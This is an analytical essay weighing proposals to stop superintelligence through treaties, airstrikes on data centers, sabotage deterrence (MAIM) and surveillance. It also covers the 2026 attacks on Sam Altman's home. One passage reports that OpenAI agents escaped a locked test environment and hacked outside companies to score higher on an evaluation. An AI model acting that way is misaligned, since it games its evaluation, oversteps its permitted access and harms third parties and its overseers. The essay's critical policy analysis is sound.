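# Surveillance, Force and Extraordinary Powers in Writing on AI Risk

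## What the proposals ask for and why

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, and some researchers fear that it would kill everyone on Earth. To prevent this, some people who share that fear have proposed that governments bomb data centers that defy an international ban, sabotage a rival country's AI projects, or watch whole populations closely enough to catch a dangerous project in time. Another proposal is for a single AI project to use its own powerful system to stop all the others. The mildest proposals are treaties and laws that halt some kinds of AI development, and even these need inspectors and penalties.

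The people who make these proposals disagree about a great deal, but they share most of an argument. They argue that superintelligence might kill everyone, that one project anywhere could be enough, and that competing companies and countries will not stop on their own. They conclude that any limit has to bind all of them, including those who never agreed to it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, some governments responded to predictions of mass famine with coercive population programs, which is a good reason to check each step of this argument separately.

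### The argument, step by step

The fear of extinction starts from the way developers make AI. Programmers write a fairly small piece of code that trains a system by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. A superintelligence with goals that nobody intended might wipe out humanity either to keep people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky adds in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but the first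 failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is decent evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their current systems, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

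Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but rejects treating it as a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices could make it very small. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that getting the risk that low would probably take many years of slowdown. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction vary widely. Scher and colleagues think the exact number hardly matters, because even a 10% chance would be unacceptable in any other field. They may be right, but a 10% risk justifies a drastic measure only if the measure would remove a good part of that risk without adding a comparable one.

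Yudkowsky argues that one project would be enough to cause disaster. If every country except Iceland banned advanced AI, data centers there could still push the technology to superintelligence, and people in the other countries would be no safer. Partial success helps in most campaigns, as when stopping one coal plant leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the air. But shutting down 5% of AI research, Yudkowsky writes, would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of the people.

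This step depends on an assumption about how well people can defend against AI that others build carelessly. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for that defense. If he is right, one reckless project is a serious threat but a survivable one. Scher and colleagues answer that some weapons, perhaps biological ones, will be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against, and that attackers may get a head start even where defenders would eventually win. Neither view has been tested. Amodei's view also seems to require careful developers to keep up with careless ones, which gives them a reason to race.

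The claim that competitors will not stop alone has the widest support of the four steps. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which says that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure (reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

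However, there is some evidence that companies do sometimes slow down alone, though not by much. Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, without waiting for anyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports a model in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate.

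The prisoner's dilemma also does not quite fit the race to superintelligence. In the textbook version, a player who defects alone gains something. If winning the race killed the winner too, a company that fully believed this would have no reason to race, whatever its rivals did. The racers must either doubt the danger or think they would handle it better than their rivals. (According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has suggested that he joined because the race would happen without him anyway.) The racers' beliefs leave more room for persuasion than the term "prisoner's dilemma" suggests, and MIRI's treaty relies on persuasion, since its drafters expect world leaders to sign once they understand the risk.

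People who accept the danger disagree about whether any limit must bind everyone. Scher and colleagues hold that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that even a joint American and Chinese halt would fail within a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants companies and democratic governments to slow the pace, with some coordination with China and continued controls on chip exports. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations to follow. His colleagues suggest in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation before working towards a limit that binds everyone.

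Opponents of a ban on superintelligence often say that it would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons, and they were wrong, because an inspection regime slowed the spread a great deal. But it did not stop the spread, and Yudkowsky himself puts North Korea's arsenal at about 50 bombs. If one superintelligence project anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, a ban has to work better than nuclear inspections did. He thinks it could because the ingredients are unusually easy to detect.

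### Why chips make enforcement look possible

The main ingredient is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, since the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year.

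AI hardware is usually measured against an Nvidia chip called the H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one H100 would need roughly 16,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A hundred thousand of them would need two months, or four at a more realistic half speed. Developers therefore put the chips together in data centers, large buildings with their own power and cooling. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is hard to hide, since it has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s (700,000 "H100-equivalents"), draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

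Lawfare gives three reasons why compute is suited to regulation. Regulators can detect it, because buying or running tens of thousands of advanced chips is conspicuous. They can deny people access to it, because chips are physical objects that a government can withhold or take away. They can also count the chips. Software is harder to detect, restrict and count because anyone can copy a file.

The supply chain is also narrow. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* estimates that Nvidia, an American company, accounts for around 70% of global chip sales. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips Nvidia designs, using lithography machines that print tiny circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* reports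 that the newest model weighs 150 tonnes and sells for about $350 million. A few governments acting together could therefore slow or track nearly all production of advanced AI chips, which is not true of many other dangerous technologies.

They would still have to deal with the chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and most of them were not at the companies best known for advanced AI. It found that five large firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute. This concentration makes inspection much easier. But the remaining 29% is roughly five million H100-equivalents, enough for dozens of training runs the size of Grok 4's, and the argument for a ban requires preventing every violation.

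The bottleneck may not last either. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers in China, some working under false names, have built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine and aim to produce working chips by 2028. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML of its suspicions about where one of the company's own machines had ended up, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026).

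A deeper problem is that researchers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three every year according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for a decade, the requirement would shrink about 59,000-fold, and a single H100 could match Grok 4's training run in around a hundred days. Trends like this rarely hold so steadily for ten years, but the requirement can also drop suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought a sevenfold saving.

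Some proposals would restrict research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if governments control only compute, progress continues through better data and algorithms. The MIRI drafters say they are not excited about restricting research, but they believe that without such restrictions ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather monitor some thousands or tens of thousands of specialists.

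### Four kinds of power

The proposed powers differ considerably in how they affect people. One is the power to monitor what others do with their chips, code or laboratories. This can be as narrow as an inspector in a data center or as broad as the "preventive policing" of whole populations that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed. Another is the power to stop a project by sabotage, seizure or attack. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which urged governments to be willing to bomb a data center that defies an international ban.

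A single AI project would use the power to act alone if it carried out a "pivotal act", a decisive step, probably taken with the help of a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. The people affected would have no vote and possibly no warning. Ordering a halt is the most familiar power, since governments often ban things. More than 50,000 people have endorsed a call, reprinted by the Center for AI Safety, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to impose a ban now, without waiting for another warning shot.

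In practice, the proposals combine these powers. A halt to AI development can't be enforced without monitoring, and if someone defies it, the signatories must decide whether to use force. MIRI's draft treaty caps the FLOP used in a training run, provides for inspections, and permits military action as a last resort. Someone who supports the cap may not have thought about the inspections or the military action.

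Many people who worry about AI risk reject some or all of these measures. Amodei opposes a general pause of any kind. The Decoder notes that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a stop or a pause, and that they disagree among themselves. Yudkowsky himself condemns attacks by individuals and sees no reason to use nuclear weapons against a data center. In an October 2026 poll cited by josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but that opinion does not imply support for any of these measures, including airstrikes.

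### Five questions for any such power

The proposals are easier to tell apart by five questions than by their tone: who authorizes the power, who is subject to it, what evidence triggers its use, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it would work.

Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from the violence of someone acting on their own. He wants force to come only from states under known rules. One commenter on his essay agreed that predictable rules are valuable but did not equate them with states. The commenter argued that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, its claim rested on keeping to norms that the king had broken. States can also be capricious, and a treaty between two great powers might look lawless to a country that never signed it.

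Each measure would harm different people. An airstrike would kill people in or near the building, and a research ban would end careers. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a halt could hurt savers who have never thought about the technology. It could also delay the medical treatments that Amodei hopes AI will find.

The MIRI treaty would allow action against a project only on "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Yet MIRI also argues for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. This makes the evidence requirement hard to apply, since a government that waits for proof may act too late, while acting sooner risks attacking a harmless project.

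Some of these measures are easier to reverse than others. A legislature can repeal a halt. The draft treaty obliges states to end an attack once the targeted work stops, but any deaths from the attack would be permanent. Inspectors and databases can outlast the emergency that justified them, and a successful pivotal act might leave nobody able to reverse it.

The severity of a danger does not determine whether a measure against it would work. Yudkowsky makes this point against people who assume that his beliefs must justify violence. He writes that killing puppies will not cure a child's cancer, however certain the parent is that the child has it. He is addressing the case of lone attackers, who cannot stop an industry by hurting one executive. The same test applies to a government with missiles, but there the answer depends on how many unmonitored chips remain and how much a project could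 do with them.

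## Airstrikes to enforce an international ban on advanced AI

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign it. He wrote in TIME on March 29 that six months was better than nothing but far too short, since learning to make superintelligence safe could reasonably take thirty years or more. Some of the article's fame comes from statements wrongly attributed to it.

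### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exemption for militaries. Governments would shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of each chip. He was tempted to exempt systems trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped that exemption as soon as it complicated matters. To keep training from moving abroad, countries would sign agreements at once and track every GPU sold.

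"Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down" discusses military force in two sentences. The first says that if intelligence showed that a country outside the international moratorium was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The second says that governments should make clear that preventing extinction from AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be ready to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

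Yudkowsky gave no other details about enforcement, such as how big a cluster would have to be to justify an airstrike, who would judge the intelligence, or what governments should try first. The gaps are understandable because he had one day to write the article, and his institute's later draft treaty fills some of them. But without a defined limit, a government can't know whether it is complying.

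He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. In a note two days later he called it a horrible last resort and predicted that everyone would die instead.

### What others said he asked for

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* wrongly reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that continued the research. He explained in a March 31 note that the strike would use conventional weapons and that the nuclear risk came from the target's possible retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

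Vice's headline is more accurate than its article, which wrongly brings in a nuclear first strike. Someone who ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange does think nuclear war would be the lesser disaster, and that view is open to many objections.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky also complains that opponents put the phrase "bombing datacenters" in quotation marks as if he had used it. He did not use it, though it is a fair summary of the plan's last step. Because the phrase leaves out the international ban, a reader could easily imagine a man with a truck bomb. The TIME article addresses governments throughout and does not ask any private person to attack anything.

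Yudkowsky's later descriptions of the plan are milder than the original. In the March 31 note, the target is a data center that might kill everyone on Earth. In 2026 he described the airstrike as a way to protect a working ban after diplomacy had failed. He may well have meant this all along, but in the article the only condition for a strike is that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster.

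The difference matters because the plan's defenders often rely on the milder version. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, an April 2026 debate on his podcast, Shapira argued that any strictly enforced treaty ultimately relies on force, and that rogue actors who break the treaty bring the consequences on themselves. His opponent, the AI engineer John Alioto, replied that this misstated Yudkowsky's position, which made no exception for countries that had never joined. Alioto was right about that, and Shapira's argument doesn't cover those countries, because they can't break a treaty they didn't sign.

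### Objections to the airstrikes

Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most international agreements bind only their members, and that an alliance threatening outsiders would be extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. One reader, commenting on a repost of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, replied that the strike was illegal and that no treaty sanctioned it, but thought Israel had made the right decision. The reader knew of no treaty that allows force against a country that has neither joined it nor attacked first. India, Pakistan and Israel all stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and no coalition bombed them for it.

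Yudkowsky answered that a plan requiring every country's signature would be impossible. If a single project can kill everyone, he is probably right. But his argument rests on necessity, and it gives no say to countries that haven't signed. Critics asked readers to imagine a small country such as Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a local disease. Foreign governments would order it to stop, under a treaty it had no part in, and bomb it if it refused.

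Other critics were more worried about nuclear war. Vice pointed out that the most likely places for a forbidden data center were the United States and China, and that an airstrike on either would start a war. The Osirak strike does little to answer this worry, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to use in retaliation. Yudkowsky's example in 2023 was Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. He argued that the allies should announce well in advance that they would strike even if Russia threatened a nuclear response, because he blames both world wars on countries' failure to make clear what they would do.

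A clear warning helps if the other side believes it and backs down. Critics tested whether it would by imagining the roles reversed, with China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The United States would almost certainly refuse, if only because giving in would invite another ultimatum. It might also speed up its research and hide its data centers. The critics added that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have milder options, such as sanctions or cutting off a country's chip supply. Those are better first steps, but they might not stop a country that already had the chips.

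The nuclear risk worth accepting depends on how dangerous the particular data center is. Suppose a strike would remove half of that danger and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the strike then saves lives on average if the data center is more likely to kill everyone than the strike is to start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the obvious result of building superintelligence, so he can accept a very high risk of war. One commenter in 2023 put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century above 10%, but the chance from any single system trained in the next five years below 1%. On that estimate, bombing Russia would be a terrible bet. Someone who also counts future generations would give extinction more weight, but the relevant risk is still that from one data center, which may be far lower than the risk from AI as a whole.

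Another objection is that airstrikes would set a precedent. If one coalition may bomb a country because it believes a technology there is deadly, other coalitions can claim the same right, and some of them will be mistaken or lying. Yudkowsky wrote that the allies should announce their intentions even if the Russian cluster posed no actual danger to humanity. This is sensible advice for avoiding a war by surprise, but it also shows that the allies' belief would trigger the attack, whether or not it was correct. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Critics suggested that a hostile AI could start a nuclear war by spreading false evidence of hidden clusters.

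Supporters replied that governments have long kept airstrikes on nuclear enrichment plants as an option, even though one more nuclear-armed state would be far less dangerous than human extinction. The comparison is reasonable and makes the proposal seem less alien than its critics suggested. But inspectors can recognize an enrichment plant by its equipment, while the equipment in a large data center may not reveal whether it is training a dangerous system or running a video service.

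### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Three years later, the argument over Yudkowsky's article turned to an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house around 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, setting fire to an outside gate, according to Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) of the Associated Press in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder*. Police say the same man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair less than an hour later and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt.

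Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he was carrying kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document allegedly called for killing AI executives and their investors, and gave names and addresses. The Associated Press reports that it also discussed "our impending extinction".

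Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer said in July that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026). A judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19.

On April 12, gunfire struck Altman's home, and police arrested two people who had allegedly fired from a car. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire, days after Molotov cocktail attack* (2026) left open whether they had chosen the house deliberately. Police gave no motive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026). Without a known motive, the shooting is not evidence of anything about AI, though people often mention it together with the Molotov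 cocktail attack.

### Whether the warnings encouraged violence

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomers" should look seriously at "what they have helped incite", as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of AI alarm, named Yudkowsky and told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Alioto argued more narrowly that the airstrike sentence is itself violent rhetoric and does harm.

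The document reportedly mentions extinction, so extinction warnings plausibly influenced whoever wrote it. But nothing in the prosecutors' account or the Associated Press report connects the attack to airstrikes or to the TIME article. Alioto may still be right that such language coarsens the debate, but this case does not support him.

Moreno-Gama had also posted on activist groups' forums. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, said he joined its public online forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI, a separate group, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack. These details show that he sought out people who feared AI, but we can't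 tell from them what he would have done if he had never read about extinction.

Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* compares the case with that of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who justified almost twenty years of bombings on the grounds that modern technology would lead to disaster. A few people out of millions could plausibly respond to forecasts of doom in this way. But AI executives, including Altman, have also warned of mass destruction, so people would still encounter many frightening forecasts if only Yudkowsky toned down his rhetoric.

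In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) argues that writers are not morally responsible for violence they neither endorse nor mean to encourage. He still thinks it is legitimate to ask whether their words make violence more likely, because a conscientious writer might choose different words if they do. Wright sees no reason to consider Yudkowsky's arguments a bigger cause of violence than the impression that rich people are blocking AI regulation. He notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes such regulation.

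Yudkowsky replies that leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, that his side does so, and that nobody can guarantee success when some people are mentally ill. He refuses to let "any madman" decide what others may discuss. This seems right, though it doesn't excuse carelessness. If the warnings are true, suppressing them could lead to far more deaths than it prevented, and if they are false, critics should show that. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejects blaming the field for the attack but wants a continuing effort to prevent radicalization, because people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to use violence.

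### Is lawful force different?

Yudkowsky's main defense distinguishes predictable, avoidable force under law from violence by individuals. He had already made part of this case on March 30, 2023, when he wrote that anyone who proposes a law is proposing force against those who defy it, and that an honest writer admits this. He thinks that laws against building new housing are wrong, but that shooting the city councilor who enforces them would still harm society. In the 2026 essay he adds that citizens know they can pay their taxes and be left alone, and that the state's violence ideally comes from a short list of sources whose rules ordinary people can learn.

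This is a good argument against firebombing Altman's house, because nobody can learn the private rules of every frightened stranger, and a society in which people had to try would be miserable. The argument works less well for airstrikes, as Yudkowsky's own example shows.

Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. The United States and China would explain that they are terrified, and that they will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders probably know how that would end for them. But he would not let that risk prevent the strike, because he believes the project threatens all life on Earth.

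The force would be predictable and avoidable for North Korea's leaders, who would have a clear warning and an easy way to prevent it. The technicians inside the building might have neither, and people in Seoul could do nothing about a retaliatory strike. The example is about as favorable as a nuclear example can be, because the two strongest countries agree and the target is isolated and has a small arsenal. If China owned the data center, the warning would be much harder to believe and much more dangerous to carry out.

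Strikes are also predictable only if the limit that triggers them is published. Yudkowsky's proposed cap on computing power would fall over the years, so a cluster that was legal when a country built it could later become a target. A treaty could address this by setting fixed dates and notice periods for lowering the cap, but the TIME article doesn't propose anything like this.

Predictable force can still be unjust. A gang that publishes its protection fees is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid a beating by paying. Yudkowsky accepts that bad laws may pass his test, and wrote in 2023 that the line between lawful and unlawful force is not always the line between right and wrong. He also wants force to come only from specially licensed sources, which would rule out the gang. But a country that never signed the treaty never licensed the coalition either. The distinction between lawful and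 unlawful force gives a strong reason to prefer an announced strike to a surprise one, but it does not establish that the coalition has any right to strike.

### Would private violence work?

Yudkowsky also argues that private attacks could not stop AI, because the industry would easily replace what it lost. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him. If a company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. No single researcher holds the crucial secret, so someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. He adds that violence would lose the movement public sympathy, and cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police.

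The claim about replacement is convincing for a single attack. The historical claim is weaker, and readers of the essay challenged it. One argued that movements that succeed through violence later hide or excuse it, and another that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence that violent protest works. A third, who had reviewed the studies on protest, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Yudkowsky also points to supporters of rapid AI development who taunt his side for not being violent, and infers that they expect to benefit from such violence. This is weak evidence, because people online taunt each other for many reasons.

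Some readers thought the attacker might have had a different aim, such as buying time or frightening others out of the industry. But a wider campaign of intimidation would not stop developers in other countries, and it would probably bring harsh policing and public disgust. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore very likely still holds, though he argues mainly against the idea that removing one person would end the race.

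On its own, this argument gives only a practical reason against violence. Yudkowsky makes that fairly plain when he writes that even someone who throws away all their morals gains nothing by doing so. He chose the argument for readers who would not be moved by an assurance that his allies are good people. It has some moral force, because a killing cannot be justified by the lives it would save if it would save none. But it gives no reason against violence that would work, so someone who shared Yudkowsky's forecast and thought they had found an effective target would need a different reason to stop.

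Yudkowsky has other reasons to oppose unlawful violence. He writes that Altman should have no fear of violence beyond the ordinary force of law, "nor fire in the night", and he counts Altman among the people he wants to save. His case for predictable force is also partly moral, based on what people owe each other if they are to live together safely. These reasons, and the ordinary rule against murder, would still apply if he were wrong about what violence can achieve.

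## Military sabotage of a rival state's AI projects

Yudkowsky's TIME article asked governments to accept a ban and enforce it by bombing data centers. Another reason for such attacks is the fear that a rival country will build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the rest. This reason doesn't depend on a ban or on a belief that AI will kill everyone. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race, particularly between the United States and China, will intensify as the technology gets closer, so more officials will probably come to share this fear.

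The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

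### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country racing for dominance through AI threatens the others whether or not it keeps control of its system. Losing control would endanger every country, while keeping it would leave rivals facing an opponent they may be unable to resist. A rival government therefore has a reason to interfere before the project is finished.

A government can sabotage a rival's AI projects because data centers are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. It can escalate in steps, each carrying the threat of the next. It starts with espionage, because it has to know what the rival is building. It then turns to covert sabotage, such as having a hacker or an insider quietly spoil a training run. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks, and after those it can physically attack the data centers or their power supply.

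*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. It also urges governments to prepare by building up their capacity for sabotage and telling rivals in advance what would provoke which response. If every country expects its rivals to sabotage a rush to superintelligence, none of them gains much by attempting one, and the leading powers have a reason to agree on a slower pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) therefore treats this form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as an alternative to racing, although slowing down an adversary is also a normal part of any race.

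Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens terrible punishment after an attack, and the threat has failed if the state has to carry it out. A state following MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is complete, and could do so many times on a small scale. This makes the threat easier to believe, but it could also lead to a long series of real attacks between nuclear powers.

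### Would the threat hold?

MAIM requires several conditions to hold. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the probability of three of the conditions, using the example of an American lead and a Chinese attack. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. Second, China must attack effectively enough to delay the American project by at least six months. Third, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney puts these at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI down by six months or more.

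These figures are one person's judgment, and the 25% may leave out the best outcome, in which American leaders never race because they expect an attack and expect to give way when it comes. Delaney mentions this possibility, but it is hard to fit into a chain of events that includes an actual attack.

China might not expect to lose its power, because it has nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of them. A government can keep its launch systems disconnected from all networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would make conquest very dangerous. China might also expect to catch up quickly, perhaps by stealing the American system, in which case it would have no need to attack.

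AI progress also offers no obvious moment to strike. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a country can add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time. Delaney replies that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, which probably makes it more cautious. This is a fair point, but a NATO pilot can see the jet, while a Chinese analyst would have to guess how capable an unreleased American system was and how soon it would be too late to stop it.

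Sabotage also works best against badly protected projects, so supporters of MAIM have an odd interest in weak security. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit someone who favors MAIM. That seems unwise, since the same weaknesses would let criminals and other governments steal the system. Delaney also suggests building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, which makes sense whether or not one supports MAIM.

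The milder forms of sabotage may also become less effective with repeated use. A cyberattack usually reveals the flaw it used, and the defender can then fix it. After a few attacks, a frightened government would disconnect its most important data centers from outside networks and screen their staff. The attacker would then have to give up or escalate. Delaney's list of escalations includes assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across the United States.

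Supporters answer that gradual escalation gives both sides time to negotiate. It might, but China could hardly demand that the United States stop racing while China continued. Delaney thinks each side would need a reliable way to check the other's compliance, because otherwise both would be tempted to build superintelligence in secret. So MAIM would eventually require much of the same inspection as a treaty, and the two governments would have to set it up after attacking each other.

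### What Jacob Stokes proposed

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centers. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His study for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, came out on August 27, 2026, and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can match humans at a wide variety of tasks. This is a lower bar than superintelligence.

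One of the nine recommendations in the study's summary is a scenario exercise in which officials would work out "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. The summary does not mention bombing. Its other recommendations include preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI.

Stokes did discuss force in the body of the study, as articles that quote it show. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage about sabotaging the leading state's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and the remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But according to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the study also calls strikes the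 most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how an earlier generation of officials had learned how nuclear weapons worked and used the science to work out policy.

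The headlines varied in accuracy. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) fairly summarizes what Stokes wanted officials to think about. Collins's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), turns a plan for an emergency into a demand. Stokes asked the government to prepare for a decision but did not recommend a strike now.

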